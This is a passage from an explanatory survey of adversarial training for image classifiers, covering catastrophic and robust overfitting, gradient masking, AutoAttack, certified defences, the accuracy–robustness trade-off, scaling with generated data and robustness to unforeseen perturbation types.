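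Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the network's weights instead. In one FGSM run, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their running average to their collapsed values. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole line, but the network lost about 70% to 77% of its robustness. Training therefore gives the weights almost no push back towards the robust region. The running average stayed robust throughout, so Pan proposes resetting the weights to it whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value.

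Pan tested the reset rule on a stronger one-step method that had collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. None of the four runs with the rule collapsed, but only one triggered a reset, and Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The rule does not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because there the average eventually drifts too.

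*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the collapse as similar to a backdoor, with the network overfitting to the attack's perturbation as if it were a trigger. This explanation fits well with label leaking.

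*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty methods using the same network design and training schedule. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results for ε = 8/255, averaged over three runs. LIET is a one-step method meant to remove label information from the training attack. AutoAttack is a stronger test than PGD.

| Training method | No attack | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Training time |
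|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 42.5% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| FGSM, random start | 77.7% | 48.3% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| Free | 75.2% | 48.8% | 44.3% | 33 min |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 52.9% | 48.0% | 94 min |
| LIET | 80.7% | 56.0% | 50.0% | 43 min |
| PGD | 85.4% | 46.3% | 44.3% | 116 min |
| PGD, averaged weights | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.5% | 117 min |

Plain FGSM scores above zero here because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best under PGD on held-out images, and for FGSM that version comes from before the collapse. The best one-step methods score within about half a point of PGD training with averaged weights and take well under half the time. A weak training attack can therefore be enough if something else keeps the loss close to linear. The random-start method was less reliable, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points in its AutoAttack score across runs, compared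 with 0.15 for PGD training with averaged weights.

### Gradient masking

LIET beats PGD training with averaged weights when the test is PGD, but loses to it under AutoAttack. The choice of test matters because an attack that follows gradients can miss harmful changes if the gradients do not lead to them. Researchers call this gradient masking, and catastrophic overfitting produces it by accident. Pan's collapsed networks had a robust accuracy of 86% under a 3-step PGD attack, but a 10-step attack broke them.

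Other models have masked gradients by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, using a different technique for each of three causes:

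- Some defences include an operation with no useful gradient, such as rounding. The attack runs the real operation forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation on the backward pass.
- Some defences change the input or the network at random. The attack averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Some defences run a long chain of computations, through which gradients shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The attack rewrites the problem in other variables to avoid the chain.

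One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The developers designed an attack for this encoding, trained against it and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30% using a smooth approximation of the encoding. The PGD-trained network from Mądry and colleagues, without the encoding, kept 47% at the same ε. Adversarial training had made the encoded network robust to the weak attack used in training, but the network had little protection against a better one.

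The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, although one of them had claimed only 16% accuracy at about half the usual ε. Athalye and colleagues also list five signs of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no size limit still fail on some inputs.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
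- A larger size limit does not raise the attack's success rate.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign, since its accuracy fell to 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another network, compared with 80% under its developers' white-box attack. However, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a model can pass the checklist, showing none of the five signs, and still mask its gradients.

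Even PGD training can mask gradients outside the perturbation set it uses. This probably explains why the MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues seemed to resist ℓ2 perturbations as large as 4.5, which can alter the digit a person sees. Its thresholding filters give PGD no gradient to follow while a pixel stays below the threshold. An attack that used only predicted labels, not gradients, showed that the network was much weaker than PGD had suggested, though still more robust than an ordinary one.

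### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Athalye and colleagues recommend adaptive attacks, which testers design for a particular defence once its details are final. These take skill and effort, and the results are hard to compare between papers. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack as a standard minimum test in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so developers can't weaken the test by choosing a poor step size. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss based on gaps between label scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that switches the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and uses no gradients, which helps against gradient masking.

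An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on 50 out of 100 images, with only 20 images in common. Either attack alone would give a robust accuracy of 50%, but together they fool the model on 80 images, so the combined robust accuracy is 20%.

RobustBench ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench covered more than 120 models by 2022 and also listed the best known accuracy for each, taking other attacks into account. Pan and Yao criticise RobustBench as a way to compare training methods because the entries differ in network design, length of training and use of extra data. A high rank may reflect a larger network rather than a better method. AutoAttack also has fixed settings and does not adapt to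 new defences, so its score is an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy.

### Certified robustness

A certificate gives a lower limit on robust accuracy by proving that no change in the perturbation set can alter the model's answer on a given input. For small networks, exact methods can compute robust accuracy itself. Wong and colleagues verified an FGSM-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.1 and found that its true robust accuracy was 96.8%. PGD had measured 97.5%, so it had missed successful attacks on less than 1% of the images. The same calculation would have taken too long at ε = 0.3 or for networks trained on larger datasets.

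Bound propagation takes less computation. It starts with the range of values each pixel may have and calculates the range each layer can output. In the earlier linear example, with weights (2, −1), input (0.5, 0.2) and ε = 0.1, the first value lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3. The score must therefore lie between 0.5 and 1.1, and because it is always positive, the answer is certified. In deeper networks the ranges become too wide, because the simplest version ignores how values depend on each other. If two units both output the same number between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always zero, but the method only narrows it to between −0.2 and 0.2. A robust network may then go uncertified unless its developers train it to keep the ranges narrow.

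Randomised smoothing works with much larger networks. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability p above one half, no change with an ℓ2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. The guarantee applies to the whole noisy voting procedure and not to the network on its own. Because p is an estimate from samples, there is also a small chance that the certificate is wrong. Running the network on many copies makes every prediction slower, and heavier noise extends the possible radius but makes the images harder to classify.

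Shafahi and colleagues report that Cohen and colleagues used smoothing in 2019 to produce the first certified defence for ImageNet, with 12% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 3. Changing every pixel value by 2/255 produces a perturbation of about that ℓ2 size, and a model trained with the one-step method of Wong and colleagues kept 43% accuracy under PGD at ε = 2/255. The gap between these figures overstates how much accuracy is lost by requiring a proof, because an ℓ2 radius of 3 also allows large changes to a few pixels, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. Still, Andriushchenko and Flammarion observed in 2020 that practitioners seemed to prefer adversarial training, which gave higher measured robustness and did not slow predictions.

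## What robustness costs in accuracy, data and computation

Adversarial training usually makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by about 8 percentage points. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) explain that a self-driving car mostly encounters normal street signs and rarely altered ones, so its designers may prefer a more accurate model without this protection.

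The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy depends on how much training data there is. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that it can raise clean accuracy when training examples are scarce, especially on MNIST, because the perturbed copies act as extra data. The benefit shrank with more examples, and on the full datasets clean accuracy fell below that of an ordinary network.

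### A distribution with an unavoidable trade-off

To show that no training method can always avoid this loss, Tsipras and colleagues constructed an artificial data source. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

x₁ = y with probability 0.95, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_d₊₁ = ηy + random noise with a standard deviation of 1

Suppose d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore relies on the weak features.

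An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label. Their average then has a mean of −0.03y, and a classifier that uses this average is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The attacker can't change the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only it is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this setting, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19% when clean accuracy is 99%, and at most 76% when clean accuracy is 96%.

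The 19% figure comes from the 5% of inputs on which the strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of these, so on the rest it must follow the weak features instead of the strong one. If an attacker shifts the weak features of an input whose strong feature is right, the result looks exactly like an unaltered input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier again follows the weak features, which now point to the wrong class. Under this attack, it can be right on at most a fifth of the other 95% of inputs, which is 19% of all inputs.

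More data would not help, because the limit comes from the distribution itself. Real digits show a similar pattern. Tsipras and colleagues found that linear classifiers trained normally on MNIST were robust when they used only features fairly well correlated with the label. Adding more weakly correlated features raised clean accuracy but reduced robustness.

### The TRADES loss

If accuracy and robustness conflict, a developer needs a way to choose between them. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts:

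robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to push them across. Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

min_θ E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_δ∈S D(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

Here f(x) is the list of probabilities that the model gives to the labels. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input. In the second term, D measures how much the model's prediction changes when an attacker perturbs the input. D is zero if the prediction stays the same, even if it is wrong, because this term doesn't use the correct label. The weight 1/λ sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy.

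TRADES searches for δ with PGD. The search cannot start at the unaltered input, where D is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the method first adds a little random noise.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect of the weight 1/λ with an extreme example. The input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates in strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips exactly has no natural error, but an attacker can always reach a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers +1 has an error of 50% on both measures. A very small 1/λ leads to the first classifier, and a very large one to the second.

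The effect is more gradual on real images. The table shows results for a small CIFAR-10 network at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255) and an MNIST network at ε = 0.1, both under PGD.

| 1/λ | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

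On CIFAR-10, the increase from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4. The increase from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by only 6 more points and lowered clean accuracy by another 5. MNIST networks lost almost no clean accuracy, probably because the task is easier.

With a larger network and 1/λ = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, so its natural error was 15.1% and its boundary error was at least 28.3%. The network from Mądry and colleagues had 47.0% robust accuracy in the same test.

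### Whether real images force a trade-off

Yang and colleagues argued that real image collections don't resemble the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. The smallest distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.212, about seven times the usual ε. On MNIST it was 0.737, more than twice the ε of 0.3 used in the earlier experiments. After setting aside a few duplicates and very noisy images, they also found well-separated classes in SVHN (photographed house numbers) and a reduced version of ImageNet.

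They then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever all classes are at least 2r apart. It picks the class with the member closest to the input. A picture of a dog is at distance zero from the dog class and at least 2r from every other class. After a change smaller than r, it is still less than r from the dog class and more than r from the others, so the classifier still labels it correctly. The proof doesn't apply to the constructed distribution because its classes overlap.

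However, this classifier needs the complete set of possible images in each class, which nobody has. Yang and colleagues measured finite collections of images, so, as they acknowledge, their result doesn't guarantee perfect accuracy on new images from the same source. Their result rules out one explanation for the trade-off on these benchmarks, that images of different classes are too close together, but it doesn't show that training can find a classifier that avoids the trade-off.

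Yang and colleagues blame the loss of accuracy on poor generalisation, meaning that the networks do much better on their training images than on new ones. A PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of unaltered training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images. Under attack, the gap between training and test accuracy was 50 points. They tried to narrow such gaps with dropout, which switches off random units during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the robust accuracy of a TRADES network from 54.4% to 62.4% and its clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%. On CIFAR-10, it improved TRADES by 2 to 4 points but did not improve the robustness of plain PGD training.

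Developers have not yet found a way to remove the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, still describe it as a major limit on the practical use of adversarial training. Their method trains one copy of a network on unaltered images and another on attacked ones. It regularly averages their parameters into a shared network, and both copies continue training from there.

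### Why robust classifiers need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) offered a theoretical reason for the large gap between training and test robustness in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In their Gaussian model, the points in each class are scattered around a centre yθ, where y is the class label (+1 or −1) and θ is a list of d numbers with an average size of about 1. Each coordinate has random noise with standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a constant times d^¼.

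A single labelled example is enough to learn an accurate linear classifier for this data, using the example multiplied by its label y as the weights. Robust accuracy requires more examples. A number proportional to ε²√d is sufficient, and Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can achieve it with fewer than about ε²√d / log d.

The difference arises because noise in the weights mostly cancels out on a new input but adds up under attack. Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 and σ is 5. Weights taken from one example equal the true values plus a lot of noise. On a new input, the score is about 10,000 on the correct side with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost always right. An attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, as in the earlier linear example. With ε = 0.25, that reduction is about 10,200, enough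 to cancel the average score and leave the classifier right about half the time. Averaging ten examples removes much of the noise from the weights, so the reduction falls to about 3,800 and the classifier withstands nearly every attack.

Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which every input value is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again needed many more examples to become robust, but a classifier that first applied a threshold to each value needed only one example. Adding a threshold to an MNIST network also greatly reduced the number of training images it needed to become robust, which fits the thresholding filters that Mądry and colleagues found in their own MNIST network.

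No amount of data removes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness in Tsipras and colleagues' distribution, whereas in the Gaussian model one classifier can be both accurate and robust, and finding it only requires more data.

### Robust overfitting

Developers usually train ordinary networks for as long as they can, because accuracy on new images keeps rising or at least holds steady. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed that training this long harms adversarially trained networks. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy on attacked test images peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the size of the training steps. It then dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

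Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. The training attack still works, unlike in catastrophic overfitting, but what the network learns from it no longer carries over to new images. The effect appeared on all four datasets they tested. On ImageNet with ε = 4/255, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 37.3% to 14.5% at the end of training.

Stopping early avoids most of the damage. With early stopping, plain PGD training had a robust error of 43.2%, compared with the 43.4% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%, so much of its apparent advantage had come from stopping at a good moment. Rice and colleagues used test images to choose when to stop, which slightly understates the error rates.

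They also tried penalising large weights, masking parts of the images and blending pairs of images. None of these beat early stopping on its own. Adding unlabelled images was the only change that did, but the results varied a lot from one pass through the data to the next.

### Unlabelled and generated images

Labels are the expensive part of a dataset, but stability under small changes doesn't depend on them. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that in the Gaussian model the extra examples needed for robustness can all be unlabelled. They then tested the idea on CIFAR-10 in three steps:

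1. Train an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled images.
2. Use it to guess labels for 500,000 similar images from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from.
3. Train a new network on all the images with the TRADES loss.

The network trained with extra images had 89.7% clean accuracy and 62.5% accuracy under the strongest attack tried, compared with 84.9% and 55.4% for TRADES without the extra images. On SVHN, using real labels instead of guessed ones for 531,000 extra images added at most one point of robust accuracy.

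Both kinds of accuracy rose together, which supports the view that a shortage of data causes part of the trade-off. But the shortage doesn't explain all of it. When Carmon and colleagues used the same 550,000 images for ordinary training, clean accuracy was 96.4%, nearly 7 points above the robust network's, and robust accuracy was zero.

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) generated extra training images instead of collecting more. They trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 alone and used it to produce up to 50 million images. A large network trained on these and the originals reached 93.3% clean accuracy and 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. The previous best AutoAttack accuracy without outside data was 66.1%, from a network that used 100 million images made by an older diffusion model. People can't tell the two generators' images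 apart, so small differences in image quality seem to affect the classifier greatly.

The generated pictures also eliminated robust overfitting. A plausible explanation is that a steady supply of fresh pictures keeps the network from memorising its training set. The benefit can't come from new information, because the diffusion model was trained only on the same 50,000 photographs.

### Scaling laws and an estimated ceiling

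*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* asks how far this approach can go. The researchers trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the loss on test images:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. B and E depend on the quality of the generated images, so better images lower the loss at every network and dataset size.

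According to the formula, Wang and colleagues had used too large a network for their data. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, about a point higher. The largest run, which used a bigger network and 300 million different generated images, reached 73.7% under AutoAttack and 93.7% on clean images.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. This extrapolates far beyond the largest run, which used a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Matching people would take 10³⁰ operations, enough to keep 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of the time busy for about 3,000 years. The prediction also assumes that the training method and type of network stay the same.

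To find out why a ceiling might exist, three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. The humans' accuracy was on average 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions. The team judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original object. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. For instance, the attack had made a horse look like another animal.

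The study's estimate of about 90% for people, close to the predicted ceiling, assumes that they could correctly label every image the network got right. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. Three volunteers from the research team are a small and unusual sample, so the match with the formula may be partly luck. Still, the invalid images weaken the argument from Yang and colleagues. No CIFAR-10 training image of another class lies within 8/255 of a test image, but an attack can produce a picture within that limit that people assign to another class. Such a picture should not keep its original label, so a perfect score on this benchmark is not a sensible goal.

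### Current scores and the computing bill

The table compares some of these methods on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The scores come from the public model tables in *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, and are a little lower than some of the PGD results above.

| Method | Extra images | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | None | 84.9% | 53.1% |
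| PGD with early stopping, Rice and colleagues, 2020 | None | 85.3% | 53.4% |
| Guessed labels, Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 500,000 collected | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Generated images, Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The last row has the highest score in those tables, whose newest entries date from 2024. Wu (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, has since reported 75.0%. That result also used generated images, but with a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the same approach reached 44.1%, compared with 42.7% for the top RobustBench entry.

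Adversarially trained networks can now come within about a percentage point of the 94.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 that RobustBench lists for an ordinary network. This comparison understates the trade-off, because the ordinary network was trained without extra images and the best ordinary classifiers score close to 100%.

On ImageNet, RobustBench uses a smaller limit of 4/255. The top entry, also a large vision transformer, has 59.7% robust accuracy and 78.6% clean accuracy. An ordinary network on the same list has 76.5% clean accuracy and 0.0% under attack. Progress has been faster than on CIFAR-10. In 2020, the one-step method of Wong and colleagues reached 26.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet.

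Much of this progress has come from using more computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits* estimates that each training step with the usual ten attack steps takes nine times the computation of an ordinary one, and Zhang and colleagues say that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower. The number of images has grown as well. The 73.7% network processed 500 million images during training, equivalent to 10,000 passes through CIFAR-10. An ordinary run of 200 passes on the same network would process 10 million. The robust network therefore needed about 50 times as many images and nine times the computation for each, or about 450 times the computation in total.

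That run took more than 10²¹ operations to train a classifier that sorts pictures of 32 by 32 pixels into ten classes. By the usual rule of thumb for language models, training the original Llama model with 7 billion parameters took about 4 × 10²², only about 40 times as much. Developers can reduce the computation needed to use a robust classifier by training a smaller network on more images. According to the scaling formula, halving the network from its most efficient size adds only about 10% to the training computation.

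## Attacks outside the set trained against

A network with a low worst-case loss over its perturbation set S may still misclassify almost every input after some change outside S, because the training loss never includes that change. Even the standard perturbation sets for images each exclude much of what the others contain.

### Perturbation sets that do not contain each other

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. The usual ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, or about 0.031, and the usual ℓ2 limit is 0.5. Under the ℓ2 limit, an attacker may change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times what the ℓ∞ limit allows. The attacker could instead change 50 values by 0.07 each, which is still more than twice the ℓ∞ limit. A change of 8/255 to every value has an ℓ2 size of 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.74, roughly three and a half times the ℓ2 limit.

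The two sets overlap, but neither contains the other. An ℓ2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over the picture moves each value by only 2.3/255. Training on one set should therefore give partial protection against attacks from the other. Many changes that people barely notice, such as rotating a picture by a few degrees, lie outside both sets.

An adversarially trained network can fail when the attacker makes a kind of change that S leaves out, such as a rotation, or makes the same kind of change but exceeds the training limit. It can also fail when the attacker stays inside S but searches it better than the training attack did, a weakness that AutoAttack exposes in networks trained against a few steps of PGD. These failures need different remedies. For example, using more attack steps in training can strengthen a weak search but will not help against rotations.

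### Tests on unforeseen attacks

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested two PGD-trained networks against twelve kinds of attack. One had been trained only against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, and the other only against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. The table shows their accuracy under some of the attacks. StAdv moves pixels by short distances, ReColor shifts colours, and the elastic attack warps the picture.

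| Attack | Trained against ℓ2 | Trained against ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 85.5% |
| ℓ2 | 70.0% | 59.4% |
| ℓ∞ | 29.4% | 51.0% |
| JPEG | 64.2% | 54.0% |
| Elastic | 45.1% | 51.0% |
| ReColor | 33.7% | 56.3% |
| Snow | 24.6% | 36.8% |
| StAdv | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| Worst of all twelve | 0.1% | 1.3% |

Training against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks gives some protection against the other, as the overlap between them suggests, but almost none against StAdv. In the last row, an image counts as correct only if all twelve attacks fail on it.

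Eight of the twelve attacks come from a later version, led by Kaufmann, of a benchmark that Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. The first version tested networks on six kinds of change that developers were not supposed to train on: ℓ1 changes (where the sum of the absolute changes to all values is limited), elastic warping, JPEG-style distortions, fog, snow and a striped pattern called Gabor noise. The attacks adjust these changes to cause errors rather than applying them at random. The fog attack, for example, uses gradients to adjust the parameters of a standard algorithm for drawing fog until the network fails. Light snow placed this way caused more errors than heavy random snow.

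Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks on 100 of the ImageNet classes. To score a network against an attack, they added up its accuracy at six sizes of that attack and divided the sum by the best total that networks trained on the same attack reached. A score of 100 means that a network does as well as if its developers had known about the attack. The table shows how scores changed as the ℓ∞ limit in training rose, on the 0-to-255 scale. The ℓ∞ scores cover test attacks with limits from 1 to 32.

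| Training limit | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Average score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

The ℓ∞ column shows how much protection extends to larger changes of the same kind. Training with a limit of 1 gave about half the possible score over limits of up to 32, so robustness fades as the changes grow but persists beyond the training limit. The last column is more worrying because, above a limit of 8, each increase made the network better against ℓ∞ attacks and worse against the unforeseen ones, at least until 32. A developer who tested only with ℓ∞ attacks would have seen steady progress up to 16.

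Training against ℓ2 changes worked better, with an average unforeseen score of up to 50.7, although it did little against fog. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together took twice the computation and reached 50.9. AugMix, which blends random alterations of each training picture and uses no attacks, raised the average score of a standard network from 13.2 to 23.2 and kept its clean accuracy at 95%. ℓ2 training scored much higher, but the version that scored best had a clean accuracy of 77%.

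*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), the largest comparison of this kind, tested 16 published CIFAR-10 networks against nine kinds of change at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. As in Kang and colleagues' work, each accuracy was divided by that of a network trained on the same attack. The best average score was 67.8 out of 100, but the highest worst-case score of any network was 3.3. Because the divisor can be at most 100%, even that network was right on at most 3.3% of pictures under its worst attack, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes.

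This worst-case score is a severe test, since one of 180 combinations of attack and strength determines it, but it shows weaknesses that the average hides. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst one, mainly because the networks got worse against elastic warping. Adding a million generated images to the training data raised the average but barely changed the worst case. Small networks also often did better than large ones, contrary to the usual finding for a single ℓ∞ attack. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues suggest that large networks overfit to the kinds of attack they have seen.

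### Why robustness to different changes can conflict

A developer who knows about several kinds of change can train on all of them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that this sometimes cannot work. They reused the artificial data source of Tsipras and colleagues, in which each input has one strong feature, usually equal to the label (+1 or −1), and many weak ones. Suppose again that there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.03 times the label.

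A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands any ℓ∞ change smaller than 1, but an ℓ1 attacker with a limit of 2 can turn that feature from +1 to −1. A classifier that averages the weak features withstands this ℓ1 attacker, who would need changes adding up to about 300 to bring the average to zero. But an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse the average by changing each weak feature by 0.06.

No classifier can do well against both attacks. The ℓ∞ attacker can lower every weak feature of a class +1 input by 0.06, which usually leaves a strong feature of +1 and weak features centred on −0.03. The ℓ1 attacker can reverse the strong feature of a class −1 input, which produces exactly the same distribution. Any answer the classifier gives on such inputs is wrong for one of the two classes. Its error averaged over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than giving every input the same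 label.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a nearly identical result for ℓ∞ changes and small rotations or shifts. If the features form a grid, a shift can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. A classifier can resist such shifts by ignoring every position where the strong feature might end up, but then it depends on the weak features, which ℓ∞ changes can reverse.

The conflict measured on real pictures is milder. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 and an ℓ1 limit of about 7.8, and let the attacker choose the more damaging change for each picture. A network trained only on ℓ∞ changes had 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes alone, but 16.4% against this attacker. Training on both kinds raised the latter figure to 61.1%. Without any conflict, the best possible result would have been 66.2%, the accuracy of a network trained and tested on ℓ1 changes alone, so the conflict lowered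 accuracy by about 5 points. The networks trained on both kinds classified all their training pictures correctly under attack, so the difficulty was in extending that robustness to new pictures.

Results were worse on MNIST, although it is the easier dataset. Networks trained separately on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes did well against them, but a single network trained on all three was right only about half the time, partly because it learned to mask its gradients. Combining the separate networks may not solve this, since an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one kind of change, may be robust to neither.

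### Training on several perturbation sets

Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways to train on several sets of allowed changes, both of which run a separate attack for each set on every picture. The average strategy trains on all the resulting pictures, which lowers the mean loss across attacks. The worst-of-several strategy trains only on the picture with the highest loss, which matches an attacker who can choose the attack. On the CIFAR-10 test with ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes, the average strategy reached 59.4% accuracy and the worst-of-several strategy reached 61.1%.

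*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* points out a weakness in both. Each attack searches only its own set and ignores what the others have found. The remedy, multi steepest descent, runs one attack over all the sets at once. At each step it does the following:

1. From the current perturbation, take the step that raises the loss fastest under each size measure. The ℓ∞ step moves every value equally, the ℓ2 step follows the gradient, and the ℓ1 step moves only the few values with the steepest slopes.
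2. Project each result back into its own set.
3. Compute the loss for each, and continue from the one with the highest loss.

The search can start with an ℓ∞ step and switch to ℓ1 steps when they become more damaging, but each perturbation it reaches lies in at least one of the allowed sets. On CIFAR-10, with limits of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1, networks trained this way had 47.0% accuracy against the worst of the three, compared with 40.6% for the simpler strategies. On MNIST the figures were 58.4% and 42.1%. The gain comes from a better search inside the same sets. The 47.0% is not comparable with the 61.1% above, because these limits allow much larger perturbations.

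Wang and colleagues also apply the parameter averaging of *Generalist++* to this conflict, training one copy of the network on ℓ∞ changes and another on ℓ2 changes.

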